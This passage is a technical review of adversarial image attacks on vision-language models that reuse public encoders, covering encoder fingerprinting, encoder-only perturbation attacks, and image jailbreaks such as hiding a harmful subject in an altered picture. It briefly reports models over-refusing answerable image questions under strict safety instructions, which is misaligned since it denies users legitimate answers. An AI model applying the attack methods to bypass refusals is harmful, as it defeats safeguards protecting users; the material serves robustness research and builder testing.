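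To find out where the encoder in a current model from one of these companies came from, a tester should look for a named checkpoint in that version's technical report or system card (the maker's published account of a model and its safety tests). If neither document names one, the tester should treat the encoder as undisclosed. OpenAI's publication of CLIP is not evidence that its products contain it.

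### What outsiders can infer from behaviour

The most direct method is Fu and colleagues' comparison of a photograph with test images made for each candidate encoder. For LLaVA-1.5, they asked the model to rate how similar each test image was to the photograph, from 0 to 1. The images made for the right version of CLIP averaged 0.73, and those for the six other candidates averaged between 0.57 and 0.66. When they removed the right version from the list, the method correctly declined to name any of the others, although one came fairly close to the threshold (1.52 standard deviations above the average, where 1.7 was required).

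These margins are narrow for only seven candidates, and a realistic list is much longer. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks at least 97 combinations of encoder and language model. The encoders include versions of SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Accuracy does not distinguish them, since three quite different encoders averaged between 43.99 and 44.26 across eleven benchmarks when paired with the same language model.

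Hill tried to identify whole products instead of encoders by sending 200 slightly altered pictures to six image-editing systems with an instruction to reproduce them exactly. Hill then used DINOv2 to measure how far each result differed from the original picture. A simple classifier identified the right system from these measurements 51.4 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent by chance. The systems fell into two groups according to how their makers had trained them, and systems with related architectures were in different groups. Behaviour can therefore help to identify a product without revealing its components.

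Researchers can compare encoders much more reliably if they have the embeddings. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the embeddings that two encoders produce for the same images, one row per image, with the average of each column subtracted. In its simplest form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and is high when both encoders arrange the images in a similar way, even if their embeddings have different lengths. In *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), a calibrated version of this measure ranked a pair of encoders from the same family above an unrelated pair about 92 per cent of the time. But this identifies a family and not a checkpoint, and a chat product does not return embeddings.

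In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) show a different source of error. Existing fingerprinting methods, which developers use to detect unauthorised copies of a model, mostly examine the language side, so they can mistake two models with the same language model but different vision encoders for the same model. Huang and colleagues instead measure how strongly each word of the prompt attends to each part of the image. This requires the model's weights, so it suits an auditor with full access. Their method for models behind an interface tests whether one model learned from another's answers, not which encoder it contains.

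### Shared blind spots

Misreading the same pictures might suggest that two models share an encoder. Interest in this idea goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024), which collected pairs of images that people can easily tell apart but that have nearly the same CLIP embedding. The paper turned these pairs into a benchmark called MMVP, on which many vision-language models did badly, including closed ones such as GPT-4V.

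Zhang's later experiments suggest that such failures are weak evidence about the encoder. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that a question was about, and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next token changed:

KL( p(· | x, q) ‖ p(· | x_blur, q) )

Here x is the picture, q is the question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Depending on the model and benchmark, the blur made almost no difference in 40 to 97 per cent of cases.

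Models often ignored the same pictures. When Zhang ranked the pictures by this measure for each model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. On a benchmark about which objects are present, the correlation was 0.45 for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, even though they have different encoders. The average was somewhat higher for models from the same family (0.51) than for models from different families (0.37), but models in the same family have more in common than their encoders.

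The information was also often lost after the encoder. Zhang took 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL had not responded to the blur and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's encoder. The classifiers could tell blurred pictures from originals 72 to 79 per cent of the time, but the models' most likely next token changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. The language models had received the information and mostly failed to use it, which can happen with any encoder.

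### Why a successful attack does not identify the encoder

A tester might also compute an adversarial image on a public encoder, see it work on a closed product, and conclude that the product contains that encoder. How much the result should change the tester's mind depends on how often the attack would have worked anyway:

odds after = odds before × P(success | same encoder) / P(success | different encoder)

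If an attack works on 60 per cent of products that contain the encoder and 40 per cent of those that do not, one success multiplies the odds that a product contains it by only 1.5. A tester who had put the chance at one in ten would raise it to about one in seven. Success with an attack computed on several encoders at once, like those Hu and colleagues used on GPT-4o, is even weaker evidence for any single encoder, because attackers design such attacks to work on many.

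A failed attack does not rule out the candidate encoder either. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four open models, each using the model's own encoder. At a perturbation budget of 0.10, Granite-Vision described the attacker's chosen picture in 47 per cent of attempts, and Phi-3.5-Vision did so in under 2 per cent. Someone trying to identify Phi's encoder would nearly always have seen the attack fail, even with the right one.

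### What a builder should record

The builder can avoid this guesswork by recording the checkpoint's name, version and source from the start, along with a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. AI4Industry's page for Kimi K3's encoder is a useful example. It lists the file and the section of the network that the weights came from, and notes that the projector is not included. The builder should also record the hash of the encoder in the finished product and the numerical precision of its weights. Google, for example, offers Gemma 4's encoders in compressed formats, and rounding the weights changes the file even if nobody has trained the encoder further.

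For each stage of training, the record should list which layers changed, what data the builder used and how much of it. Moonshot AI does much of this for Kimi K2.5 in one table, which gives the kinds of data, the number of tokens and the trained components for three stages. The word "fine-tuned" alone is not enough, because it could mean a brief adjustment to the last layer or 15 trillion tokens of training on the whole encoder.

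Preprocessing belongs in the record because the same encoder produces different embeddings if the picture reaches it at a different size. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same square. Gemma 4 preserves its proportions as far as possible and limits the number of visual tokens, N, each of which covers 48 by 48 pixels. For an image of height H and width W, the software multiplies both sides by

√(N × 48² / (H × W))

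and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. With N = 280, a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high becomes 912 by 672, which produces 19 × 14 = 266 tokens. A test image made for a different size would reach the encoder with its pixels resampled, and the attack might fail for that reason alone. The record should therefore include the resizing method, any cropping, the scaling of colour values, and the layer whose output goes to the projector.

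## Testing a model whose exact encoder is public

A company that uses a frozen public encoder hides only its projector and language model. Both come after the encoder, so they protect the product only if they can correct the encoder's errors.

### Two images with the same embedding

In the formula y = L(M(f(x)), t), the picture x affects the answer only through f(x). Suppose an attacker alters a photograph x into x′ so that f(x′) = f(z), where z is a picture of something else. The projector then produces the same tokens for both:

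M(f(x′)) = M(f(z)), and therefore L(M(f(x′)), t) = L(M(f(z)), t)

This is true for every question t and for any M and L, whether or not the attacker knows them. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may phrase the two answers differently, but it draws both from the same probabilities. A better language model or a filter that checks the embeddings couldn't distinguish x′ from z either, because it would receive the same input for both.

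A toy example shows how a small change to the pixels can have this effect. Take an image of four pixels in a row, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and a linear encoder that turns them into two numbers:

f(x) = (10x₁ − 10x₂, 10x₃ − 10x₄)

| Image | Pixels | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| x, plain grey | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) |
| z, light on the left and dark on the right | 0.90, 0.86, 0.10, 0.14 | (0.4, −0.4) |
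| x′, the altered grey image | 0.52, 0.48, 0.48, 0.52 | (0.4, −0.4) |

No pixel in x′ differs from x by more than 0.02, or about 5/255, so a person would still see plain grey. But this encoder discards the overall brightness of each half and multiplies small differences between neighbouring pixels by ten. It gives x′ the same embedding as z, so later components receive no information that the picture was grey.

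A real encoder may never give two different images exactly the same embedding. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in 338,688 numbers and outputs 576 × 1,024 = 589,824, so it could give every image its own embedding. In practice, an attacker has to use a close match, and whether the model treats the two images alike then also depends on its hidden parts.

Suppose the attacker of the toy encoder may change each pixel by only 0.01. The best altered image has the embedding (0.2, −0.2), halfway to the target. Suppose the secret projector subtracts the second number from the first, and the language model reports a light and a dark half whenever the result is above a threshold. The result is 0 for x, 0.8 for z and 0.4 for the altered image, so the attack works if the threshold is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.5. An attacker who does not know the threshold can't predict whether the attack will work. If each pixel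 may change by 0.02, the threshold no longer matters.

If the projector multiplies embeddings by a matrix W, the difference between x′ and z after projection is at most σ_max(W) times the difference before it. σ_max(W), the largest singular value of W, is the most that W can stretch any vector. The closer the attacker brings the two embeddings, the less information the hidden parts receive that could distinguish x′ from z.

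### The two objectives

In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that brings the embedding as close as possible to that of the chosen picture z:

minimise D(f(x + δ), f(z)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

In an untargeted attack, the attacker moves the embedding as far as possible from that of the original:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)), under the same limit

D measures the distance between embeddings. In both cases the attacker follows the gradient of D through f in small steps and cuts back any change larger than ε. Neither objective includes the question t, so the attacker can use the same image whatever the user asks.

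An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because almost any large change to the embedding is enough. A targeted attack has to move the embedding into one particular region, which may not be possible within the budget.

Researchers described this kind of attacker soon after builders began to reuse CLIP. In *AdvCLIP* (2023), the attacker downloads or buys an encoder without knowing how it will be used, and tries to disrupt every system built on it. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) applied the idea to vision-language models. It computed images on an encoder and used them to attack several models that shared it. LLaVA, Otter and OpenFlamingo, for example, all contained OpenAI's CLIP.

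### VEAttack and the path through the projector

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack that uses only the vision encoder. The attack minimises the average cosine similarity between each patch token and its original value. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

They first asked whether a change in the encoder's output must survive the projector. Let Δ be a lower limit on the size of that change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the patch tokens. Their Proposition 1 is that, for a linear projector with matrix W,

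‖M(f(x′)) − M(f(x))‖ ≥ σ_min(W) Δ

where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W, the factor that applies in the direction W shrinks most. The proof is short: the change after projection is the original change multiplied by W, and W cannot shrink any vector by more than this factor. Mei and colleagues give a value of about 0.597 for the projection layer of LLaVA-1.5's smaller version. With a linear projector of that kind, a change of 100 in the encoder's output would still be at least 59.7 when it reached the language model. The attacker does not need to know W, as long as σ_min(W) is above zero.

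Not every design meets this condition. A matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, as in the original LLaVA, can preserve every direction. Qwen3-VL's projector, however, takes 4,608 numbers for each block of four patches and returns 4,096. Even a linear projector of that shape would erase some changes completely, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

LLaVA-1.5 does not meet the assumptions either, because its projector is not linear. Between the projector's two layers, a nonlinear function maps most negative values to nearly zero, so two different inputs can give almost the same output. The 0.597 figure therefore cannot be a guarantee for the whole projector.

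The proposition also does not establish whether the model's answer changes. In Zhang's experiments with blurred pictures, the encoder's output often differed measurably while the model's most likely next word stayed the same. Because the proposition gives a minimum change, it is relevant only to untargeted attacks. A targeted attack needs the altered image to be close to the target, which depends on σ_max(W) instead.

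### Why patch tokens are the better target

Some earlier attacks tried to change CLIP's class token, which LLaVA-1.5 does not use, so they affect that model only through side effects on the patch tokens. According to Proposition 2 in *VEAttack*, the resulting change in the patch tokens is at most about 3/√n of the change in the class token, where n is the number of patches. For an image of 256 patches, the limit is about 3/16, or 19 per cent.

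The derivation covers a single attention layer in which the class token attends almost equally to every patch, and it assumes that changes keep the same size through the earlier layers. The figure of 3 also depends on one of the layer's matrices stretching vectors by a factor close to 1. Mei and colleagues measured a factor of 1.23, which by their formula raises the 3 to about 4 and makes the limit 25 per cent. The argument is therefore rough, but their experiments support it.

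They scored captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption's phrases with those in human-written captions. With no attack, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. At a budget of 2/255, attacking the class token lowered the score to 43.6, attacking both kinds of token lowered it to 22.0, and attacking only the patch tokens lowered it to 10.8. Including the class token weakened the attack, presumably because part of the budget went towards changing an output that the model ignores.

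The choice of distance made just as much difference. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the score fell only to 46.9. A builder who tested only the Euclidean version would have greatly underestimated the risk.

### How much VEAttack degrades the answers

The main experiments tested OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, all with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder. Each attack took 100 steps and used 500 randomly chosen images. The scores below are averages over the three models.

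| Test | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captions, Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| Questions about text in pictures, TextVQA (accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions, VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

At 4/255, the captions lose almost all connection with the picture. In one example, the model described a game controller that was not there.

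The 75.7 per cent degradation that Mei and colleagues report for question answering comes from TextVQA alone. On VQAv2, the models still answered 36 per cent of questions correctly. Mei and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on the user's words when answering a question than when writing a caption. They measured the share of attention going to the user's instructions at 0.47 for questions and 0.35 for captions. Many general questions also have a likely answer that a model can guess without seeing the picture, but guessing is much harder when it has to read a sign.

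The same group later strengthened the attack in *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which pushes the patch tokens away from the original and towards the average embedding of a group of very different pictures. It gives more weight to the patches that contribute most to the class token, because a model keeps much of its ability even when half of its patch tokens are missing. The attack lowered scores by an average of 75.1 per cent across several tasks and models.

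Attacks computed on a surrogate encoder usually need budgets of 8/255 or 16/255. *PA-Attack* compares one such attack at 16/255 with encoder-only attacks at 2/255, and the surrogate attack still did less damage than the paper's own method. The comparison is uneven because the surrogate attack was designed to make models see a chosen object, which is harder than causing any error. A fairer comparison uses VEAttack with different encoders. Images computed on Qwen-VL's encoder at 16/255 left LLaVA-1.5 with a caption score of 119.4, about the same as with no attack, while images computed on LLaVA-1.5's own encoder at 2/255 reduced it to 10.8. Surrogate attacks can do much better when attackers design them for transfer, as Hu and colleagues did against GPT-4o, but with an exact copy of the encoder, a small budget is enough.

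### Making the model describe a chosen picture

In August 2026, Zini and colleagues published tests of both objectives on four open models. For the targeted attacks, they paired 1,000 photographs at random with 1,000 others, so one attempt might try to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. They measured the distance between embeddings by mean squared error and ran 50 steps per image. A separate language model then compared one-sentence descriptions. A targeted attack succeeded if the description of the altered image matched the chosen picture, and an untargeted attack succeeded if the description no longer matched the original.

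| Model | Encoder's share of all weights | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The smallest budget here, 0.05, is about 13/255, roughly three times the larger budget in the main VEAttack experiments. At 0.20, each colour value can change by up to a fifth of its full range, which people would probably notice.

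The encoder's share of the weights does not predict how vulnerable a model is. FastVLM has 7.8 billion weights, only 125 million of them in the encoder, but untargeted attacks on it almost always succeeded. A company that used this encoder and kept everything else secret would hide more than 98 per cent of the model without preventing those attacks. The share falls further as language models grow, to 0.9 per cent in the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen, which has the same encoder as the version that Zini and colleagues tested.

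Attacking only the encoder was also faster. Making an adversarial image for Qwen2.5-VL this way took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor, while an attempt through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

### Why Phi-3.5-Vision resisted targeted attacks

Zini and colleagues had full access to Phi-3.5-Vision's encoder, but their targeted attack nearly always failed on the model, and a larger budget did not help. They call the model an outlier but do not explain why the attack failed.

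Phi-3.5-Vision is not robust in general, since untargeted attacks on it succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a model they call Phi3, using all its weights. They made it produce sentences of their choice in 78 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the user's prompt. At 4/255, they also made it deny that a clearly visible object was in the picture 99.8 per cent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2 per cent, because they do not specify which version of Phi3 they used and producing a fixed sentence is a different task from describing a chosen picture. But the results make it unlikely that Phi models are generally immune to small changes in a picture.

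How Phi-3.5-Vision divides images may be part of the explanation. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and splits a large picture into a grid of blocks, which the encoder processes separately. An attacker then has to match the target in every block. If the attacker computes the perturbation for one resized view, the model may receive different pixels from the ones the attacker optimised. Nobody has tested this explanation on Phi-3.5-Vision, and it would also have to explain why the untargeted attacks succeeded.

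The attack may also have matched the wrong embeddings. Some models give easy access to the encoder's intermediate layers and others only to its final output, so Zini and colleagues had to adapt their method to each model. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, measured how much the choice of layer matters in Qwen3-VL, which passes on embeddings from four depths of its encoder. They counted a success only if the model named the chosen object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. At 4/255, their attack succeeded in 12.6 per cent of cases when it matched only the last layer's output, and in 50.1 per cent when it matched only the outputs of the three earlier layers.

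Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that Zini and colleagues' attack was fairly weak. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang and colleagues replaced the original object completely in 33.0 per cent of attempts at 4/255 and 66.1 per cent at 8/255. Zini and colleagues reached 9.2 per cent at about 13/255, even though their criterion for success was less demanding. The studies used different model sizes and pictures, but the method probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the token at the same position in the target picture, used cosine similarity instead of squared error, and ran 500 steps instead of 50.

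The attack matched the tokens after the projector, which an attacker with only the encoder could not do. On Qwen3-VL, however, it succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time when it matched the embeddings from just before the projector's main layers, compared with 38.2 per cent when it matched the tokens after the projector. An attacker therefore seems to gain little from knowing the projector.

They also adapted PA-Attack to aim at a chosen picture. It never met their criterion on still images from Qwen3-VL, even at 16/255, where their own attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Someone who tried only the adapted PA-Attack could easily have concluded that Qwen3-VL was immune to targeted attacks.

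Their method also has limits, as it did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps. LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision both use CLIP ViT-L/14, so that encoder may be hard to steer towards a particular picture, but two failures with different methods are not enough to show this. Phi-3.5-Vision's resistance is best treated as an open question until someone tests it with several stronger attacks that match the exact embeddings its projector receives.

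### What a builder should measure

An outside researcher can test only the published parts of a product, but its builder has all the weights and can measure directly what secrecy contributes. Let A_enc be the success rate of the best attack that uses only the encoder, and A_full the success rate of the best attack that uses any of the weights. The protection that comes from hiding the projector and the language model is then

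A_full − A_enc

This difference can't be negative, because an attacker with all the weights can also run the encoder-only attack. But the end-to-end attack can be the weaker of the two. On Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues' end-to-end attack levelled off at about 24 per cent, while matching embeddings before the projector's main layers achieved 47.1 per cent. With these attacks, hiding Qwen3-VL's language model would have provided no protection against a targeted attack at 4/255.

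Mei and colleagues' results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 allow a similar calculation, using scores instead of success rates. At 4/255, VEAttack reduced the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 7.1, and the strongest end-to-end attack reduced it to 3.1. Hiding the rest of the model would therefore have preserved 4 points, or about 3 per cent of the original score. On TextVQA, accuracy fell from 37.1 per cent to 10.1 with VEAttack and to zero with the end-to-end attack, so secrecy would have preserved about 27 per cent of the original accuracy. Secrecy thus gave some protection for question answering but very little for captioning.

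The advantage of the end-to-end attack also depends on knowing what the user will ask. When Mei and colleagues used it to make images that spoil answers to VQAv2 questions, accuracy on those questions fell to 25.3 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for VEAttack. But the same images left the caption score at 58.5, compared with 7.1 for VEAttack. A builder should therefore test each image on several tasks, including ones the attack was not designed for.

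The test should use the product's own resizing and cropping and the embeddings from the layer that feeds the projector. It should include more than one encoder-only objective, because the choice of tokens, layers and distance has changed results several times over. Budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would allow comparison with most of the studies above.

The builder also needs to know how often the model goes wrong without an attack. Phi3 denied the presence of a visible object in 6.7 per cent of Wang and colleagues' unaltered pictures. Random noise of the same size as the perturbation is another useful control. Zini and colleagues did not report this control, so we cannot tell how many of their untargeted successes required a deliberate attack.

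Targeted and untargeted success need separate scores. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested a different kind of attack, computed on several whole models and then transferred to ordinary photographs. At 16/255 it disturbed 66.4 per cent of the answers, but only 0.756 per cent contained anything related to the attacker's chosen message. Partial success is also common. In the Qwen3-VL tests at 4/255, the model confirmed that the chosen object was present in 80.6 per cent of cases, about twice as often as it met the full criterion. It sometimes merged the two pictures, for example describing the target's cat on the stone steps of the original photograph.

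If both A_enc and A_full are low, the model's design protects it, and publishing the weights would not change that. Llama 3.2 Vision may be an example. Its weights are public, and in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 percentage points under attack, compared with 36.0 for LLaVA, although Llama started with lower accuracy.

If A_full is high and A_enc stays close to the result for random noise, hiding the later parts helps against the tested attacks. Phi-3.5-Vision might be such a case for targeted attacks. A builder who gets this result should repeat the test whenever researchers publish a stronger encoder-only attack, because the protection depends on attackers not finding a better objective.

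Keeping the rest of the model secret adds no protection if A_enc is well above the random-noise result and about equal to A_full on every task and at every budget that matters to the builder. With 500 images for each attack and success rates near 90 per cent, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could be due to chance. A builder who finds no larger difference should assume that attackers can make the product misread pictures as often as they could if all its weights were public.

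## Telling a misread image from a harmful answer

An attacker who can make a product misread a picture cannot necessarily make it give a harmful answer. If a model describes a dog as a bedside lamp, the mistake is harmless. A model can also correctly recognise a weapon in a photograph and then give dangerous advice about it when it should have refused. Companies often worry more about this second failure, which attackers try to cause with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it should have turned down.

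In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to harmlessly worded requests, where the danger came from the picture or from the combination of picture and text. In 37 per cent of cases, the model seemed not to notice the dangerous element. In the other 63 per cent, it responded to that element but did not treat it as a reason for caution. A better vision encoder would probably prevent few of the unsafe answers in this larger group.

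The opposite error also occurs. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found that models under strict safety instructions often refused questions about images that they answered correctly under default instructions. Suppressing the internal signals linked to refusal restored the answers, so the models had still taken in the visual information.

If the user's text is harmless on its own, a jailbreak through the picture has to succeed twice:

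P(harmful answer) = P(model reads the hidden content) × P(model answers, given that it reads it)

An encoder-only attack raises the first probability. The second depends mainly on how the company trained its model to refuse.

### A request split between text and picture

The claim that public encoders endanger closed language models goes back to Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. They reasoned that developers train language models to refuse harmful text, so an attacker should put the harmful subject in a picture and refer to it only vaguely in the written request. To hide that subject from people and filters, the attacker alters a harmless-looking picture until CLIP gives it nearly the same embedding as a chosen target. The attack uses only the encoder and took 10 to 15 minutes per picture on one modest graphics processor.

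They compared four kinds of target:

- harmful words, as embedded by CLIP's text network
- a picture of those words
- a picture of a harmful object or scene
- a picture with both the words and the object

The tests covered eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibits, including violence and self-harm. Each category had eight altered pictures, two for each kind of target, and two written requests. Shayegani and colleagues sent every combination to two models 25 times, for a total of 6,400 queries (2 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 25). Human raters counted an answer as a success if it was harmful in the way its category described, even if it came with a warning. They counted a refusal or a mere description of the object as a failure.

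| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words, through the text network | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of an object or scene | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The first row is a rough control. The same written requests almost never led to harmful answers when the picture failed to convey its subject, so in the other rows the harmful content must have come through the picture. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the lower rates for LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its poorer understanding of images, which corresponds to a lower first probability in the formula, and warn against concluding that the model is safer.

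The percentages are less precise than one might expect from 6,400 queries. Each figure in the table averages 800 answers, but these came from only 16 pictures, and repeating a query 25 times does little to show how a new picture would do. The published algorithm also sets no perturbation budget and can start from random noise or a white background, so the rates are not comparable with those for attacks limited to 4/255.

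The jailbreak results also lack a comparison with the undisguised target pictures. LLaVA may have given harmful answers mainly because it rarely refused such requests about any picture.

### The modality gap

The text targets failed even though OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with words. The likely reason is the modality gap, which *Mind the Gap* (2022) had already described and named. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions. A photograph of a dog is closer to the caption "a dog" than to other captions, but still far from all of them.

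CLIP's training objective allows this because it compares captions only with one another. Let uᵢ be the embedding of picture i and vⱼ that of caption j, with similarity s(i, j) = uᵢ · vⱼ. Suppose one moves every caption by the same vector g. The similarity becomes

uᵢ · (vⱼ + g) = s(i, j) + uᵢ · g

The extra term is the same for every caption, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in CLIP's penalty for picture i by the same factor and cancels. The penalty for each caption also stays the same if uᵢ · g is equal for all pictures. This ignores the fact that CLIP scales all its embeddings to length 1, but it shows that training can rank the captions correctly and still leave a gap between the picture and caption embeddings.

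Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, it results from the random starting weights and the course of contrastive training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews this kind of explanation alongside experiments that found neither the starting conditions nor differences in the data to be the cause.

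An attacker who matches a picture to a text embedding pushes the picture's embedding into a region where ordinary pictures don't fall. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that the language model then receives input unlike anything it saw in training. CLIP's text network also produces only a single summary embedding for each caption, while LLaVA uses patch tokens, so a text target gives the attacker nothing to match those tokens to. The gap between text and image embeddings offers no real protection, however, because an attacker can write the words in a picture and use that picture as the target.

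### What the experiment showed about closed models

Shayegani and colleagues measured jailbreaks only on two open models. Their paper also shows Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing following instructions in an uploaded picture, but those instructions were written as readable text, so making the picture required no encoder or gradient.

Disguised instructions worked poorly even on the open models. In one test, Shayegani and colleagues altered pictures to match the embeddings of four written commands, most of them harmless, and asked the models to read the text in the picture. At the normal level of randomness, LLaVA followed the commands between 0 and 21 per cent of the time. It often failed to follow a command even when given the text undisguised, because it had been trained to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them.

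The warning about closed models was therefore an inference. A closed product that contains CLIP will probably misread the altered picture, but whether it then gives a harmful answer depends on its refusal training, which the experiment did not test.

### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

A year later, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested more than 40 open models, including 18 that they built themselves by combining six language models with three sets of vision encoders. They looked for a single picture that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests, using the end-to-end objective

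minimise −Σₙ log p(rₙ | tₙ, x′)

where x′ is the picture, tₙ is a request from a fixed list, and rₙ is the harmful response that the attacker wants. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, then judged whether the answers to requests outside that list were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

The attack always worked on the model used to compute it, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference. Pictures computed on eight models at once worked on all eight and failed on every model outside the group.

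Schaeffer and colleagues then tried models that were nearly identical. When two models started from the same weights but one had seen additional training data, the score on the second rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60, compared with about 87.5 on the attacked model. They also attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the picture on later versions of the same model. After three passes the score was about 40 per cent, where the model scored about 30 without an attack. Only a small part of the effect was left:

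(40 − 30) / (87.5 − 30) ≈ 17 per cent

The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, so even an attacker with a perfect copy of it would have lost most of the attack's effect. The image transferred strongly when the attack used eight models that closely resembled the target, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a company's private model.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. An earlier paper reported some, and they suggest that its scoring partly explains the disagreement. That paper counted an answer as a success unless it began with a stock refusal phrase, so even nonsense could count, and it gave no results for the models without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues entered one of its example requests without an image, the model gave almost the same harmful answer.

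### Why the two results are compatible

Shayegani and colleagues tried to alter an image so that its embedding matched that of a particular picture. The match should carry over to other products with the same frozen encoder. Developers train the projector and language model to interpret the embeddings of ordinary pictures, and the altered image's embedding resembles one of these.

Schaeffer and colleagues had no target picture, so their attack could use any embedding that pushed one particular projector and language model towards the chosen responses, even if it corresponded to nothing recognisable. A different projector turns such an embedding into different tokens, and a different language model may respond to them differently. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a 512-by-512-pixel picture leaves the attacker too much freedom, because so many pictures can break any one model that the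 attack is unlikely to find one that would also break others.

The end-to-end attacker also has a broader goal, which is to find one image that makes the model comply with a wide range of openly harmful requests. An encoder-only attack makes the model read one image as another and leaves its refusal training in place. Hiding the language model's weights therefore makes a general jailbreak harder to compute but does not prevent the substitution. Neither study tested this explanation directly, which would require running both objectives on the same models with the same scoring.

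The models also differed from typical commercial products. A survey in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper found that neither LLaVA nor LLaMA-Adapter V2 had received safety training as a vision-language model, and that the language model inside LLaMA-Adapter V2 had received none. The success rates of 87 and 63 per cent may therefore reflect weak refusals as much as a strong attack.

### Do images act on representations?

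Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general explanation. They distinguish attacks on a model's input data, which can transfer to another model, from attacks on its internal representations, which transfer only if the other model arranges its representations similarly. They argue that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that an image acts more like a direct change to its internal state.

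Their mathematical example has two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers, and outputs w · φ(x). The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Since Q cancels out, any change to x has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the representation itself, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

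If Q is a random rotation or reflection and δ is the most damaging vector of its size for the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero and has a typical magnitude of about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, the length of a token in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this is about 1.2 per cent, so almost none of the effect carries over.

Gupta and colleagues computed text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They then compared how the models represented the same images and found that no two models had similar representations after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the image tokens directly against a language model, the attack did transfer. They conclude that the projector normally stops image jailbreaks from transferring. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues,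 who found no transfer between models that differed only in whether the projector had a separate first stage of training.

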